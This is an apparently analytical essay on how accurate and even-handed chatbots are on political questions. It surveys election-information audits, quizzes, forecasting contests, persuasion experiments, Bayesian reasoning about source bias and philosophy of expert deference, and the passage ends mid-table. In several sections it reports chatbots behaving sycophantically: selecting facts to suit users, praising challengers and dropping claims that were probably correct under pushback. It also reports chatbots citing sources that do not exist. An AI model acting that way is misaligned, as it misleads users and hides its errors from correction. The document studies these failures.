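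The experts noted that answers about Romania's health system described staff shortages, low spending and informal payments but mostly left out the hospital fires and infection scandals that dominate the news there. Answers about secularism in France often omitted the 2004 law on religious symbols, the 2010 law on face coverings and the 2021 law on "separatism". Every sentence in such an answer can be true, and a foreign reader wouldn't notice the gap. But an expert who marks an answer down for an omission is judging what matters, and a Romanian health minister might judge differently. Dragomir and colleagues accept that another panel could have given different scores, especially on topics such as caste and secularism.

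A party is the best source for its own official position. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) used the positions that German and Dutch parties had given to two voting advice services before the 2025 national elections. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where a party stood on an issue and supplied a passage explaining its position. They then removed the passage, made it vague, added a contradictory one, hid it among irrelevant ones or replaced it with an opposing party's position. They used other models to judge whether each answer was faithful to the passage, impartial and suitably confident.

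The models met 97 per cent of the criteria on average when given clear passages about the German parties. The figure fell to 86 per cent with the passage missing, 85 per cent with a vague one and 80 per cent with a contradictory one. When passages contradicted each other in the German tests, GPT and Qwen often followed whichever came first, but this didn't happen in the Dutch tests. The models also toned down the parties' language, most of all the far-right AfD's, so a voter might think its position was milder than the party intended.

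However, the benchmark measures faithfulness to documents, which isn't the same as truth. When the researchers gave models a passage that attributed the opposing party's position to the party in question, the models passed by repeating it, and did almost as well as with the real passages. When the passage was missing, GPT declined to answer every time and earned full marks. Claude usually said that the evidence was missing but sometimes answered from memory anyway, and 93 per cent of those answers matched the party's real position. The benchmark still marked them down. The penalty has some justification, because parties change their positions after a model's training ends, but it seems harsh when the model has warned the reader and is nearly always right.

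A party's own statement is also evidence only of the party's position. If a party promises that a ban on racial preferences will raise graduation rates, a model can report the promise accurately whether or not the ban would have that effect.

### Voting rules and ballots

Registration deadlines and candidate lists have official answers, which are the same for supporters of every party. Before the 2026 midterms, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, including Google's two AI search features. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers about 63 close races and reports large gaps between the English and Spanish answers.

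McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that about 14 per cent of answers about how to vote in October's data were wrong or outdated. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit that ran the test replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 5.9 per cent of answers contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

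The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri and that Claude listed local Wyoming politicians as candidates for federal office. The chatbots didn't identify the address's congressional district in 48 per cent of cases. Many errors came from websites that had apparently used AI to produce incorrect information.

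A third test produced a much higher error rate. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots, and nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The same study found that 90 per cent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Failure rates rise with the number of ways an answer can fail, and long answers have more room for error than short ones. Comparing these percentages therefore can't show whether chatbots are improving.

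The chatbots made many mistakes even on questions where election offices supply the answers, which are the least disputed available. This suggests that their errors on political questions often have nothing to do with ideology. For example, a model that uses an out-of-date page about Michigan will mislead both Republicans and Democrats.

### Partisan sources

An accurate answer may still rely on a partisan source without identifying it as partisan. In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of 168 election answers from seven chatbots. Its prompts involved twelve websites that look like local newspapers but have ties to political groups, six on each side. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 per cent of the answers cited at least one such site and only one answer identified a site as partisan.

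Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 per cent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 per cent. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published far more during the period, so the gap may not reflect a preference in the models. The rates for individual chatbots ranged from 70.8 per cent for ChatGPT (17 answers) to 29.2 per cent for Grok (7 answers), but each rate is based on only 24 answers. The prompts focused on these sites, so the audit doesn't show how often the sites appear in answers to ordinary questions.

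NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a browser extension that displays ratings of news sources inside chatbots. Its audit also measured disclosure rather than accuracy, and a site with political backers can still report a candidate's voting record correctly. Failing to disclose that backing matters most when readers can't easily check an answer and have to take it partly on trust.

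### A quiz with a disputed key

The research group Just Facts wrote 100 multiple-choice questions to test whether chatbots repeat falsehoods popular on the left or the right. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* gives the share of these questions that the paid versions of four chatbots answered correctly.

| Chatbot | Questions about falsehoods from the right | Questions about falsehoods from the left |
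|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

Just Facts settled its plan before questioning the chatbots and published the questions and answers. The gap between the two sides was statistically significant only for ChatGPT. The two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty, but that can't fully explain the gaps, because Grok did better on the set where the other chatbots did worse.

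The questions were meant to have answers that no informed person could honestly deny. Some come close, such as whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation (it ranked fifth among 36 developed countries in 2020). The answers to others depend heavily on wording. One asks what share of households with children have at least one child who goes hungry because of poverty "on an average day", and the answer is less than 1 per cent. The share would be higher if the question asked about any point in a year. Both figures could be correct, and each would suit a different side of an argument about food aid.

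In another case, the answer key is doubtful. Just Facts asked whether the total death rate in the main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines was higher among people who took the vaccine or the placebo. Its answer is "about the same", because deaths were rare and the difference was not statistically significant. Claude answered "vaccine", which Just Facts counted as a right-leaning falsehood. But the rate was 13 per cent higher in the vaccine group, so Claude's answer was literally correct. It was also misleading, since a difference that small could easily be chance. Whether to mark it wrong depends on whether the question is about what happened in the trials or what the trials show about vaccines.

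The chatbots' citations were much worse than their answers. Of the 419 sources the chatbots supplied, only 46 per cent existed and supported the answer. This finding is harder to dispute than the scores, because anyone can check whether a web page exists. A correct answer may therefore not have come from the source linked under it.

A quiz like this tests recall of the facts its writers considered important, and factual recall is one part of epistemic integrity. An opposing group could write 100 equally accurate questions and find a different gap in scores. An adversarial collaboration between the two groups would be more convincing, but they might have to drop many of the questions people argue about most.

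### Events as the key

Forecasting tests avoid disputes over the correct answers because later events determine them. A model that overestimates one party's chances, or predicts success for every policy its other answers support, will lose points when those predictions turn out wrong.

Forecasting contests reward honesty about uncertainty as well. Metaculus, a site that runs such contests, commonly compares two forecasters by the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If one gave it probability $p$ and the other gave it $q$, the first one's lead is

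$$100 \times \ln\frac{p}{q}$$

A forecaster who believes an event is 70 per cent likely gets the best expected score by saying 70 per cent. Claiming certainty brings a slightly higher score if the event happens but a far lower one if it doesn't.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year before that. If these points follow the formula above, a 20-point lead is like giving a 70 per cent chance to something that happens when the other team gives it 57 per cent, and a 0.26-point lead is like 70 per cent against 69.8. AI systems also took the top two places in September 2026 in the Metaculus Cup, which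 is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

This is the best result for AI in any of these tests, and it is hard to explain as agreement with somebody's politics. But it comes from a team of the ten best forecasting bots, not the free chatbot that a voter consults, and a bot can forecast well and still give the wrong registration deadline. The questions also cover much more than politics, so a high average could hide a partisan error on a few of them. A tester could check for this by separating the questions whose outcomes would please the left from those that would please the right, and seeing whether the model was overconfident about either set.

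People still have to choose the questions and define what counts as an answer. Even the answer to a numerical question, such as "Will more than 10 per cent of Harvard's students be Black next autumn?", could depend on Harvard's choice to leave out students who didn't report their race. Forecasters can deal with this by naming the exact figure and its source in advance, which is easier than agreeing afterwards on whether a claim was half true or mostly true.

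Later events are less useful for checking claims about cause and effect. A model can forecast graduation rates in a state that bans racial preferences, but nobody can observe what the rates would have been without the ban. It can forecast what the next study of Black men's earnings will find, but the study could still be wrong. No event will settle whether a policy is fair. If a model predicted that a court would find an admissions policy discriminatory, a correct prediction would show only that the model was right about how the judges would rule, not whether the policy was fair.

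## Whether people accept answers that contradict them, and when they should

An accurate answer can't correct a person's belief if they reject the answer, and people who accept answers too readily will also accept mistakes. Researchers have studied both problems by having chatbots contradict people's beliefs. People in these studies were fairly willing to change their minds, but less so after hearing that the chatbot favours the other party.

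### A warning before the conversation

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, surveyed Americans about six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. These included the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing, and that each job an immigrant takes means one job fewer for a citizen. Of the people first questioned, 93 per cent held at least one of the six. In the experiment, 2,144 people each discussed one of their own misconceptions with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) over three rounds. The researchers had told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

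Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank waiting screen, and another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT had been trained on a lot of material favouring the other party and might lean that way. The last group read the same warning plus facts about Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, for instance, and Democrats read about the $1 million he gave to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. The facts were true, but each participant read only those that made Altman look like an opponent.

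Agreement with the misconception, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by an average of 1.20 points among people who saw the blank screen, 0.93 among those who saw the shorter party warning and 0.86 among those who saw the longer one. The longer warning made the conversation 28 per cent less persuasive (95 per cent confidence interval: 16 to 40 per cent) and cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent. The general warning had almost no effect. People were warier of a source that seemed to be on the other side than of one that might be biased in some unknown direction.

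In the transcripts, people who saw the longer warning wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they dismissed the model or stopped making an effort. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning, in which people defend their party's side because it is theirs. But someone who has just read that a source may be slanted also has an honest reason to question it more closely, and the transcripts don't show which explanation is right.

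The warning's effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats. The researchers measured beliefs right after a short conversation with one model, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. One of the six misconceptions, that the federal government *should* cut spending in hard times as a household does, was partly a value judgement, so talking someone out of it isn't quite the same as correcting a fact.

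In an earlier experiment, reported in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025) told participants that they would talk with a human expert, an ordinary person or ChatGPT, when all of them talked with GPT-4o. Their certainty in false beliefs fell, and 29 per cent switched to a more accurate view. The exceptions were Republican-aligned beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. The human-expert label made the conversations more persuasive, but the ChatGPT label did not. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results show that a partisan reputation can still make ChatGPT's arguments less persuasive.

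### Chatbots with a known lean

For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), researchers built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to express left-leaning principles, and the other used right-leaning outlets and principles. Both also cited fact-checking organisations where possible. In two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, asked a chatbot about each one and rated it again. The table shows the average change in trust.

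| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the chatbot wrongly judged a true headline to be false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. The chatbot's politics made little difference. But in the first study, where everyone used both chatbots, people's trust in true headlines far from their own politics rose less if the chatbot's politics also seemed far from theirs. There was no such pattern for false headlines.

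This result seems to differ from DiGiuseppe and Robison's, but the tasks differed too. Their participants had just stated a belief and then read an explicit warning about the source. Participants in the headline studies only judged news they may never have seen before, and they learned each chatbot's lean from a list of example outlets and from its answers. A famous chatbot's reputation may also matter more than an unfamiliar one's lean, since Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok. The headline studies had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so part of the change may come from participants doing what they thought the researchers expected.

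When people follow verdicts this readily, the benefit depends on the chatbot's accuracy. In a 2024 experiment cited by He and colleagues, DeVerna and colleagues found that ChatGPT labelled only 15 per cent of true headlines as true, and that its fact-checks didn't necessarily help people tell true headlines from false ones. The two newer chatbots labelled between 80 and 91 per cent of true headlines correctly. Based on the averages from the first study, a chatbot that recognised 85 per cent of true headlines and called the rest false would raise trust in true headlines by about 0.65 points. One that recognised 15 per cent and called the rest unverifiable would lower it by about 0.4 points.

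In the second study, where people chose which chatbot to use, 88.8 per cent of liberals and 75.4 per cent of moderates chose the left-leaning one, while 64.2 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People may therefore accept corrections from an opposing chatbot in an experiment but seldom use one in ordinary life.

### Chatbots compared with web search

Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot about immigration will probably look it up some other way. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere compared chatbots with search engines in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). They assigned 1,147 people to investigate two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with one tool or the other. Both tools increased belief in true statements and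 reduced belief in false ones. Research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, and the difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02.

The word "effectively" in the title is a little strong. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of up to 0.05 either way would be negligible, but the uncertainty around their estimate ran from −0.09 to 0.13. The trial therefore found no evidence that either tool was better, but a modest difference is still possible. The chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are also out of date. Researching with either tool moved people towards progressive views by about the same amount, so a shift to the left after using a chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it.

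Luettgau and colleagues also surveyed 2,499 British voters after the July 2024 election. Among those who had used chatbots for political information, 62 per cent thought the chatbots were politically neutral. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research in which people saw chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and so resisted opposing views less.

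### How agreement affects perceived bias

How neutral people think a chatbot is depends partly on whether it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 people talked with GPT-4o, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). Some discussed gun control with a version told to affirm their views, some with a version told to challenge them, and some with an ordinary version. A comparison group talked about cats and dogs.

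Participants tended to see chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased. But a chatbot instructed to affirm a person's views is biased, as is one instructed to challenge them.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot that agreed with users made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while one that disagreed made them 2.28 points less extreme. An ordinary chatbot did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. In the third experiment, which tested validation and facts separately, agreeing chatbots made attitudes more extreme than disagreeing ones did only when they supplied facts, which they selected to suit the user. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

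These are small shifts from one conversation, and Luettgau and colleagues found nothing similar for factual beliefs. When they told GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed, people's belief in true and false statements changed about as much as it did with ordinary GPT-4o. Attitudes to gun control may be easier to harden than beliefs about particular facts. But misjudging bias is still a problem, because people who want a neutral chatbot may choose one that agrees with them. Stanford (2026) reports that people seeking personal advice also preferred agreeable models and came away surer that they were in the right.

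### How much a source's word should count

It can be reasonable to discount an answer from a biased source. When the evidence for a claim $H$ is a source's word, the strength by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds is the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{source asserts } H \mid H \text{ is true})}{P(\text{source asserts } H \mid H \text{ is false})}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that California's ban on racial preferences lowered Hispanic applicants' wages, and a chatbot tells them that it did. If the chatbot would say this 80 per cent of the time when it was true and 20 per cent of the time when it was false, the answer multiplies the odds by 4, from 0.25 to 1. The probability rises to 50 per cent.

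Now suppose the chatbot favours the defenders of racial preferences and would report a fall 60 per cent of the time even if there had been none. The ratio is then 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, which raises the odds to 0.33 and the probability to only 25 per cent. The person should therefore believe the same answer much less than in the first case.

The discount should depend on which way the answer goes. If the leaning chatbot reports that wages did *not* fall, the ratio in favour of no fall is 0.4/0.2, or 2, so its answer is stronger evidence when it goes against its lean than when it follows it. The economic misconceptions offer a test of whether people reason this way. A Democrat who has read that ChatGPT leans right would expect it to argue against rent control. If it argues that tax cuts *don't* pay for themselves, it is going against its supposed lean, and the warning is a much weaker reason to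 doubt it. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warning's effect persisted after they accounted for whether a misconception fitted the person's party. This suggests that many people treated the lean as a reason to distrust the model in general.

Still, they didn't discount it very heavily. The lean in the wage example cut the rise in confidence by five-sixths, from 30 points to 5. The comparison is rough, because agreement on a scale from 0 to 4 isn't a probability, but a cut of 28 per cent would correspond to a ratio of about 2.8, as if the source asserted the claim 28 per cent of the time when it was false instead of 20 per cent. That seems a fair response to facts about training data and a chief executive's donations.

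A chatbot also gives reasons, some of which people can judge without trusting it. Altman's donations don't weaken an argument against rent control, for example. But a source can mislead people by selecting true facts, and they can't see what it left out. In this experiment, the researchers had told ChatGPT to persuade, so it was selecting its arguments. That gave participants a good reason to be wary, but those who became wary had been warned for a different reason.

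A source that agrees with the user regardless of the truth has a ratio of 1, so its agreement is no evidence at all. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out what happens when people don't realise this. Suppose a user has some initial evidence $d_0$, forms a guess and shares it, and the chatbot then generates an example $d_1$ that fits the guess. Averaged over the guesses a user might make and the examples the chatbot might give, confidence in any hypothesis $h$ stays where it was:

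$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = P(h \mid d_0)$$

A group of such users therefore gets no closer to the truth, but each user grows more confident because they keep seeing examples that fit their own guess. This can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly and has no wish for their guess to be right.

The researchers tested this on 557 people, who had to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is that they increase by two, and a sequence such as 8-10-12 fits both. When GPT-5.1 ran the task without special instructions about which sequences to show, only 5.9 per cent of people found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random even numbers. The ordinary model also inflated people's confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic.

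Sequences chosen to contradict people's guesses helped less than random ones. Of the people shown contradicting sequences, 14.1 per cent found the rule, compared with 8.4 per cent of those shown confirming sequences, a difference that could be chance. A chatbot that always disagrees is therefore a poor remedy for one that always agrees, because both choose what to show based on what the user thinks. Users can easily get a more informative answer by asking their question before revealing their own view.

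### Judging an expert without being one

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how someone who lacks the knowledge to settle a question can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He compares the problem to that of a juror with two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman doesn't count someone as an expert based on reputation alone; an expert must know many more truths about a subject than most people, have fewer false beliefs about it and be able to use that knowledge to answer new questions.

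Goldman's novice either has no opinion on the subject or isn't confident enough in it to judge the experts by it. People who ask chatbots about politics often do have opinions, and they use them to judge the source. Scientists judge one another this way too, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration, and it works for them because they know the subject. A person who believes that tax cuts pay for themselves and judges ChatGPT this way will rate it lower when it correctly says they don't.

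For people who can set their own opinion aside, Goldman proposes five kinds of evidence, and each can be applied to a chatbot.

A novice may be unable to follow two economists' statistics but can still notice if one answers the other's objections and the other doesn't. Chatbots make this harder because they can argue fluently for almost anything. A user can give one chatbot's best objection to another and see whether the reply addresses it. If the second chatbot backs down, that is only weak evidence that the objection was sound, because models sometimes back down when someone disagrees without giving a reason.

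A claim gains support when other experts accept it. For a chatbot's answer about wages after California's ban, those experts would be economists who have studied the records, including those who disagree with Bleemer. Agreement from other chatbots is weaker support.

*Credentials.* People often judge an expert by their degrees, jobs and reputation among other experts. A chatbot's nearest equivalents are independent tests, such as those that compare it with fact-checkers. The results apply to the version tested, and the next version may do better on one subject and worse on another.

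A tobacco company's scientist has an interest in finding that smoking is safe. A chatbot's developer may want users to come back, which is a reason to make the chatbot agree with them. The developer may also want to avoid angering a government or to spread its owner's opinions. Users can learn about some of these motives from the news, but they can't see the instructions given to the people who rate the chatbot's answers. Sam Altman's political donations are weak evidence about ChatGPT, particularly since he has given to both sides.

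A source's track record is probably the best test when one is available. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculations, but can look up on the predicted day and see whether there is an eclipse. Similarly, a voter can compare a chatbot's registration deadline with the election office's, and a forecasting contest shows how often a model's predictions come true. It is hard to extend that record to other questions, such as the effects of affirmative action or its fairness.

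*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* grants that novices are unlikely to settle such disputes themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably lead them to a better justified judgement. That doubt seems right in the dispute over how California's ban affected Black applicants' later lives. Economists with good credentials disagree, their arguments turn on statistical methods, and neither side has a record of successful predictions that a newspaper reader could check. A novice should probably remain undecided, and a chatbot that states one result with confidence claims more than the evidence supports. The tests are more useful for ruling out bad sources, such as a chatbot that cites pages that don't exist.

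### When several chatbots agree

People sometimes ask three or four chatbots the same question and trust the result if the answers match. Agreement is weaker evidence if the chatbots are likely to make the same mistakes.

Take again the person whose confidence rose to 50 per cent on the word of one chatbot with a ratio of 4. If a second chatbot is equally reliable and makes its mistakes independently, its agreement multiplies the odds by another 4 and takes the probability to 80 per cent. If the second always repeats the first, its agreement would be certain whether the claim was true or false, so the probability stays at 50. An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose the second chatbot repeats the first half of the time and otherwise answers independently. The ratio for its agreement is then

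$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1.5$$

and the probability rises only to 60 per cent.

Chatbots can all repeat a false claim without copying one another directly, because they learn from many of the same websites and books, where the claim may be common, and may find the same page when they search. Amayuelas and colleagues' experiment with 11 models gives some evidence of shared tendencies, since the pattern of leanings across languages and topics in any ten models helped predict the pattern in the eleventh. Four matching answers based on one out-of-date page about Michigan's registration deadline are little better as evidence than one answer. It is better to follow the links and see whether they lead to different evidence.

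Goldman makes the same point about followers of a guru. If they would believe whatever the guru believed, true or false, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that this principle does not always hold. One reason to doubt it is that followers may have chosen their leader well. If a thousand doctors accept a specialist's advice because each has seen it work, their agreement is evidence that the specialist is reliable, even if none of them has checked the latest recommendation. Developers could play a similar role if they tested which sources were reliable before training on them. But they would have to do this testing separately, and users can't easily tell whether they did.

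### Taking one side on everything

People discount answers from the other party partly because they think their own party is usually right. Joshi challenges that confidence, arguing that a party could be right on many unrelated issues only if its opponents were reliably wrong on all of them.

Suppose there are nine unrelated issues with two sides each, and a given party is as likely to be right as wrong on each. The chance that it is right on all nine is 1 in 512, and the chance that it is right on at least seven is about 9 per cent. A committed partisan who thinks their party beats these odds needs some reason to believe it is unusually reliable. Joshi grants that a party could serve as a kind of oracle if it were reliable and its supporters had good evidence of that, but they would still have to explain why the other side is consistently wrong.

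Joshi concludes that partisans should moderate their beliefs. How much they should do so depends on how much more often they think their own side is right than the other, since someone who sees only a slight difference has little to explain. The argument still applies if politics has more than a single left-right dimension. Joshi discusses research that finds two clusters of issues, one racial and economic and the other religious, and replies that issues within a cluster can still be unrelated, such as immigration and the minimum wage in the first.

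An opponent could say that something less obvious than logic connects the issues. Perhaps one side pays more attention to careful research, or gives more weight to liberty on every question. Closer attention to research would explain how one side could be right more often on matters of fact, but a partisan would need evidence of this from outside their own party. A consistent emphasis on liberty would explain why a side's opinions go together, but it wouldn't show that they are correct.

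The argument makes a contradictory answer more informative, though it doesn't identify which beliefs are wrong. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that their party is right about the minimum wage, and a source with a ratio of 4 tells them it is wrong. Their confidence falls to about 69 per cent, so they keep their view. If Joshi's argument had already lowered their confidence to 70 per cent, the same answer would reduce it to about 37 per cent and they would change their mind. Rejecting the answer because it sounds like the other party's would be a mistake, since that party is almost certainly right about something.

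### Deferring on moral and political matters

In *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, Woodard defines deference as believing something because someone else believes it. A person who defers may give the other's opinion full or only partial weight, may also know the reasons for it, and may hold the belief only until they have time to look into it.

The case for deferring to others on political questions is that the alternatives are worse. Nobody has time to study the minimum wage, vaccine rules and university admissions properly, and amateurs who try can become confident and mistaken. Voters who suspended judgement on everything would have no basis for choosing how to vote. Several philosophers therefore defend deferring to people in one's own party, arguing that a shared party is a sign of shared values. Someone who has the same values as a voter and knows more about wages will probably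 reach the conclusion the voter would have reached had they studied the issue.

Woodard objects that people more often take their values from their party than choose a party to fit their values. People who do this let the party decide what matters as well as what works. Woodard also argues that relying on fellow partisans can be irrational and unreliable, which fits Joshi's doubts about whole parties being right.

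A chatbot has some advantages over a political party as a source of guidance. It can summarise research on the minimum wage in a minute and answer questions about it, so users need less time to think the issue through for themselves. It can also reason from the user's own values, such as by explaining which admissions policy would do most for students from poor families. The user then relies on the chatbot for facts and reasoning but still chooses the goal. A sycophantic model would undermine this by adjusting the facts to fit the user's apparent politics, so the user would in effect be deferring to their own opinion.

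Deferring to others about values themselves is more controversial. Its defenders can point out that some people judge moral questions better than others. A Harvard graduate whose daughter is about to apply has an obvious interest in thinking that preferences for graduates' children are fair, and might do better to trust a thoughtful person with nothing at stake. If trusting that person is reasonable, it isn't obvious why trusting a chatbot could never be.

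One objection to taking a chatbot's answer on trust is that the resulting belief comes without understanding. Someone who thinks racial preferences are unfair only because a chatbot said so can't explain why to a student who lost out, or tell whether the same reasoning applies to preferences for athletes. This is a good reason to ask for the argument, but a weaker reason to ignore the answer, because people can also understand bad arguments, and doing the right thing sometimes matters more than knowing why it is right.

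The lack of a track record is a more serious problem. Under Goldman's definition, a moral expert must know many moral truths, but even moral realists have no agreed list of them to test a chatbot against. For anti-realists, there is no moral expertise, though a chatbot might still help people see what their own principles imply.

The likelihood ratio for a chatbot's bare verdict on fairness is unknown, and users have little reason to assume it is far from 1, so the verdict alone gives them little reason to change their minds. The chatbot's arguments can give them a better one. If a critic of racial preferences reads the case for group redress and can't answer it, they have a reason to reconsider, even if the chatbot is a poor judge of morality.

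Politics also requires people to go along with decisions they think are mistaken. Woodard calls this practical deference and gives the example of accepting an election result without believing the voters chose well. A university that supports racial preferences must likewise obey the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling but can still think the judges got it wrong. The duty to comply comes from the court's legal authority, which a chatbot doesn't have, however accurate it is.

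## How disagreement with a chatbot comes to light

A chatbot usually answers one person in private, so other people can't look for mistakes in the answer as lawyers, journalists and other judges can with a court's published reasons. If a chatbot gives a voter in Michigan the wrong registration deadline, nobody else sees the mistake, and the voter may not notice until the deadline has passed. Disagreement can still surface when users dispute an answer, developers assign models to argue opposite sides, people compare or switch chatbots, or someone posts a public correction.

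### Arguing back

The easiest way to dispute an answer is to tell the chatbot that it is wrong. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, simulated this with 14 models. Each model answered 210 questions on subjects including politics, law and health, and a scripted user then challenged the answer. Some challenges disputed the claim or the evidence for it, while others questioned the model's competence or its right to give advice. The factual challenges ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". The 2,310 scenarios produced 32,340 replies, which another model classified.

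The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies, softened it in 18.4 per cent, dropped it in 15.1 per cent and replaced it with a different one in 1.5 per cent. They validated the user in 85 per cent of replies, for example by praising the objection, and openly resisted in only 2.3 per cent. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, but in 59 per cent of those the claim hadn't changed, so users will often be mistaken if they take an apology to mean that the chatbot has corrected itself.

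The challenges contained no new evidence, and about 96 per cent of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct, so most of the factual claims that models dropped were probably right. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 per cent. These figures are approximate, because two people who classified the same 100 replies agreed only 69 per cent of the time on what had happened to the claim. They mostly differed over whether a model had softened its claim, and agreed more often on whether it had kept or dropped it.

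Models referred the user to an outside expert or source in 57.3 per cent of replies defending health advice, but in 14.3 per cent of replies defending political advice. Alnasser and colleagues suggest this is because politics has no recognised expert to defer to, whereas health has doctors. Someone who disputes a political answer is therefore more likely to be left with no source other than the chatbot.

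### How sycophancy hides a dispute

Suppose a defender and a critic of racial preferences each ask a sycophantic chatbot what happened after California's ban. It tells the defender that Hispanic applicants' wages fell and tells the critic that minority graduation rates rose. Researchers have reported both results, but each user hears only the one that supports their view. Neither has any reason to dispute the answer, and both can cite the same chatbot if they later argue with each other.

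On a question with one right answer, sycophancy can reduce the number of mistakes and still make them harder to find. Suppose that 100 people ask the question, half believing the right answer and half the same wrong one, and that a fifth of those the chatbot contradicts check its answer. A chatbot that gives everyone that wrong answer contradicts the 50 people who were right, and 10 of them check. A sycophantic chatbot gives the wrong answer only to the 50 people who already believed it. It makes half as many mistakes, but it contradicts nobody, so nobody checks. Its developer receives no complaints and may conclude that the answers are good.

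Alnasser and colleagues' results don't show how often chatbots tailor their answers to a user's politics, because their simulated users didn't reveal a political position before asking. A model can keep its answer when someone says "That's baseless" and still select facts to suit a user who has mentioned voting Republican. A tester can check for this by asking the same question once as a defender and once as a critic, then comparing the answers. Ordinary users could do the same, but few would think to, because people tend to see a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased.

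### Models assigned to opposite sides

Developers can also build disagreement into a system by using one model's objections to test another's judgement. In the TRUST project's system for rating political statements, one model reads each statement critically, another gives a balanced reading, and a third looks for the most charitable interpretation. Fixed rules combine the models' scores, and a large difference between the scores triggers a second round.

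*When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) tested whether models keep to these roles, using 30 English and 30 German statements. Gemini fact-checked each statement five times and Mistral Large combined the results into one report, so both models helped write the evidence they later used in their roles. Each model read the report, scored the statement's factual quality and explained its assessment. Mistral Large then classified each explanation as critical, balanced or charitable. The table shows how often three models kept their assigned role on the English statements.

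| Factual score the model gave | Claude, charitable | Mistral, charitable | Gemini, critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (selectively distorted) | 0% | 31% | 78% |
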